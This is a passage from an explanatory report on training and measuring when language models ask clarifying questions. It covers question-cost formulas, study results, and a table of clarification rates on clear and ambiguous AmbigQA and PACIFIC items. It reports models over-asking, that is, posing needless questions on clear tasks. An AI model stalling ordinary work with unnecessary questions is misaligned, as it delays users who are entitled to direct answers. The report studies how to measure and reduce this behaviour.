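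No single number of questions is likely to suit everyone. In the study by Dou and colleagues, some pairs of people used the same assistant to write about the same topic, and in 42 percent of these pairs, the two people's ratings of the interaction differed by more than one point out of ten.

### Ways to limit asking

**A cost per question.** A developer who has to use a simulator that always answers can correct for it by charging more. Dividing both sides of the formula by a gives

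(1 − p)(H − L) > c ÷ a

so the policy learns the right limit if each question costs c ÷ a instead of c. For the user who answers 60 percent of the time, the cost would be 0.17 instead of 0.1. The correction fails when answerability varies between questions. If tenants can supply the leaving date 95 percent of the time but the notice period only 40 percent, the right costs are about 0.11 and 0.25. A flat cost would make the policy ask about the notice period too often or about the date too rarely.

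The steerable policy of Berant and colleagues shows that a stated penalty for asking questions controls how often a model asks them. But they tested it only with simulated users, so their result doesn't show how large the penalty should be when the users are real people.

Zhao and colleagues also tested their models under a stricter rule that allowed one question and then required an answer. For the model trained on false premises, redundant questions about them fell from 46.3 to 26.8 percent. The limit had no obvious effect on needless first questions, since the two trained models still answered only 50.0 and 62.5 percent of the clear tasks directly. A limit also cuts off useful questions. Accuracy on questions with missing details dropped from 61.5 to 27.1 percent, although part of this drop occurred because the stricter rule also fails any model that tries to answer on its first turn.

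Berant and colleagues included unambiguous questions in both training and testing. The AmbigQA data had one for every two ambiguous questions, and PACIFIC had equal numbers of each. The table shows how often the model asked for clarification, averaged over all the costs. The last row gives the rate for an ideal policy that picks the action with the best average reward in hindsight.

| | AmbigQA, ambiguous | AmbigQA, clear | PACIFIC, ambiguous | PACIFIC, clear |
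|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.8% | 64.8% | 18.0% | 4.8% |
| After training | 40.3% | 26.5% | 42.9% | 20.6% |
| Ideal in hindsight | 35.8% | 20.0% | 43.5% | 15.6% |

On AmbigQA, the untrained model asked about clear questions almost as often as about ambiguous ones, and training widened the difference. The trained model asked about clear questions only five to six percentage points more often than the ideal policy. The ideal rate isn't zero, presumably because asking carried no penalty in a third of the conversations and a reply from a simulated user who knows the intended meaning can still help a little. This small excess is the best sign that training on both clear and ambiguous questions keeps over-asking small. However, the researchers also varied the penalty and didn't train a version on ambiguous questions alone, so the results don't isolate the effect of mixing the two.

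Clear requests are just as important for measurement. On PACIFIC, the rate of asking for clarification on clear questions rose from 4.8 to 20.6 percent, which a test with only ambiguous questions would not have shown. The roughly eight clear tasks in IN3 are enough to raise a suspicion about AskBench's models, but a developer would need several hundred to measure how often a model asks unnecessary questions.
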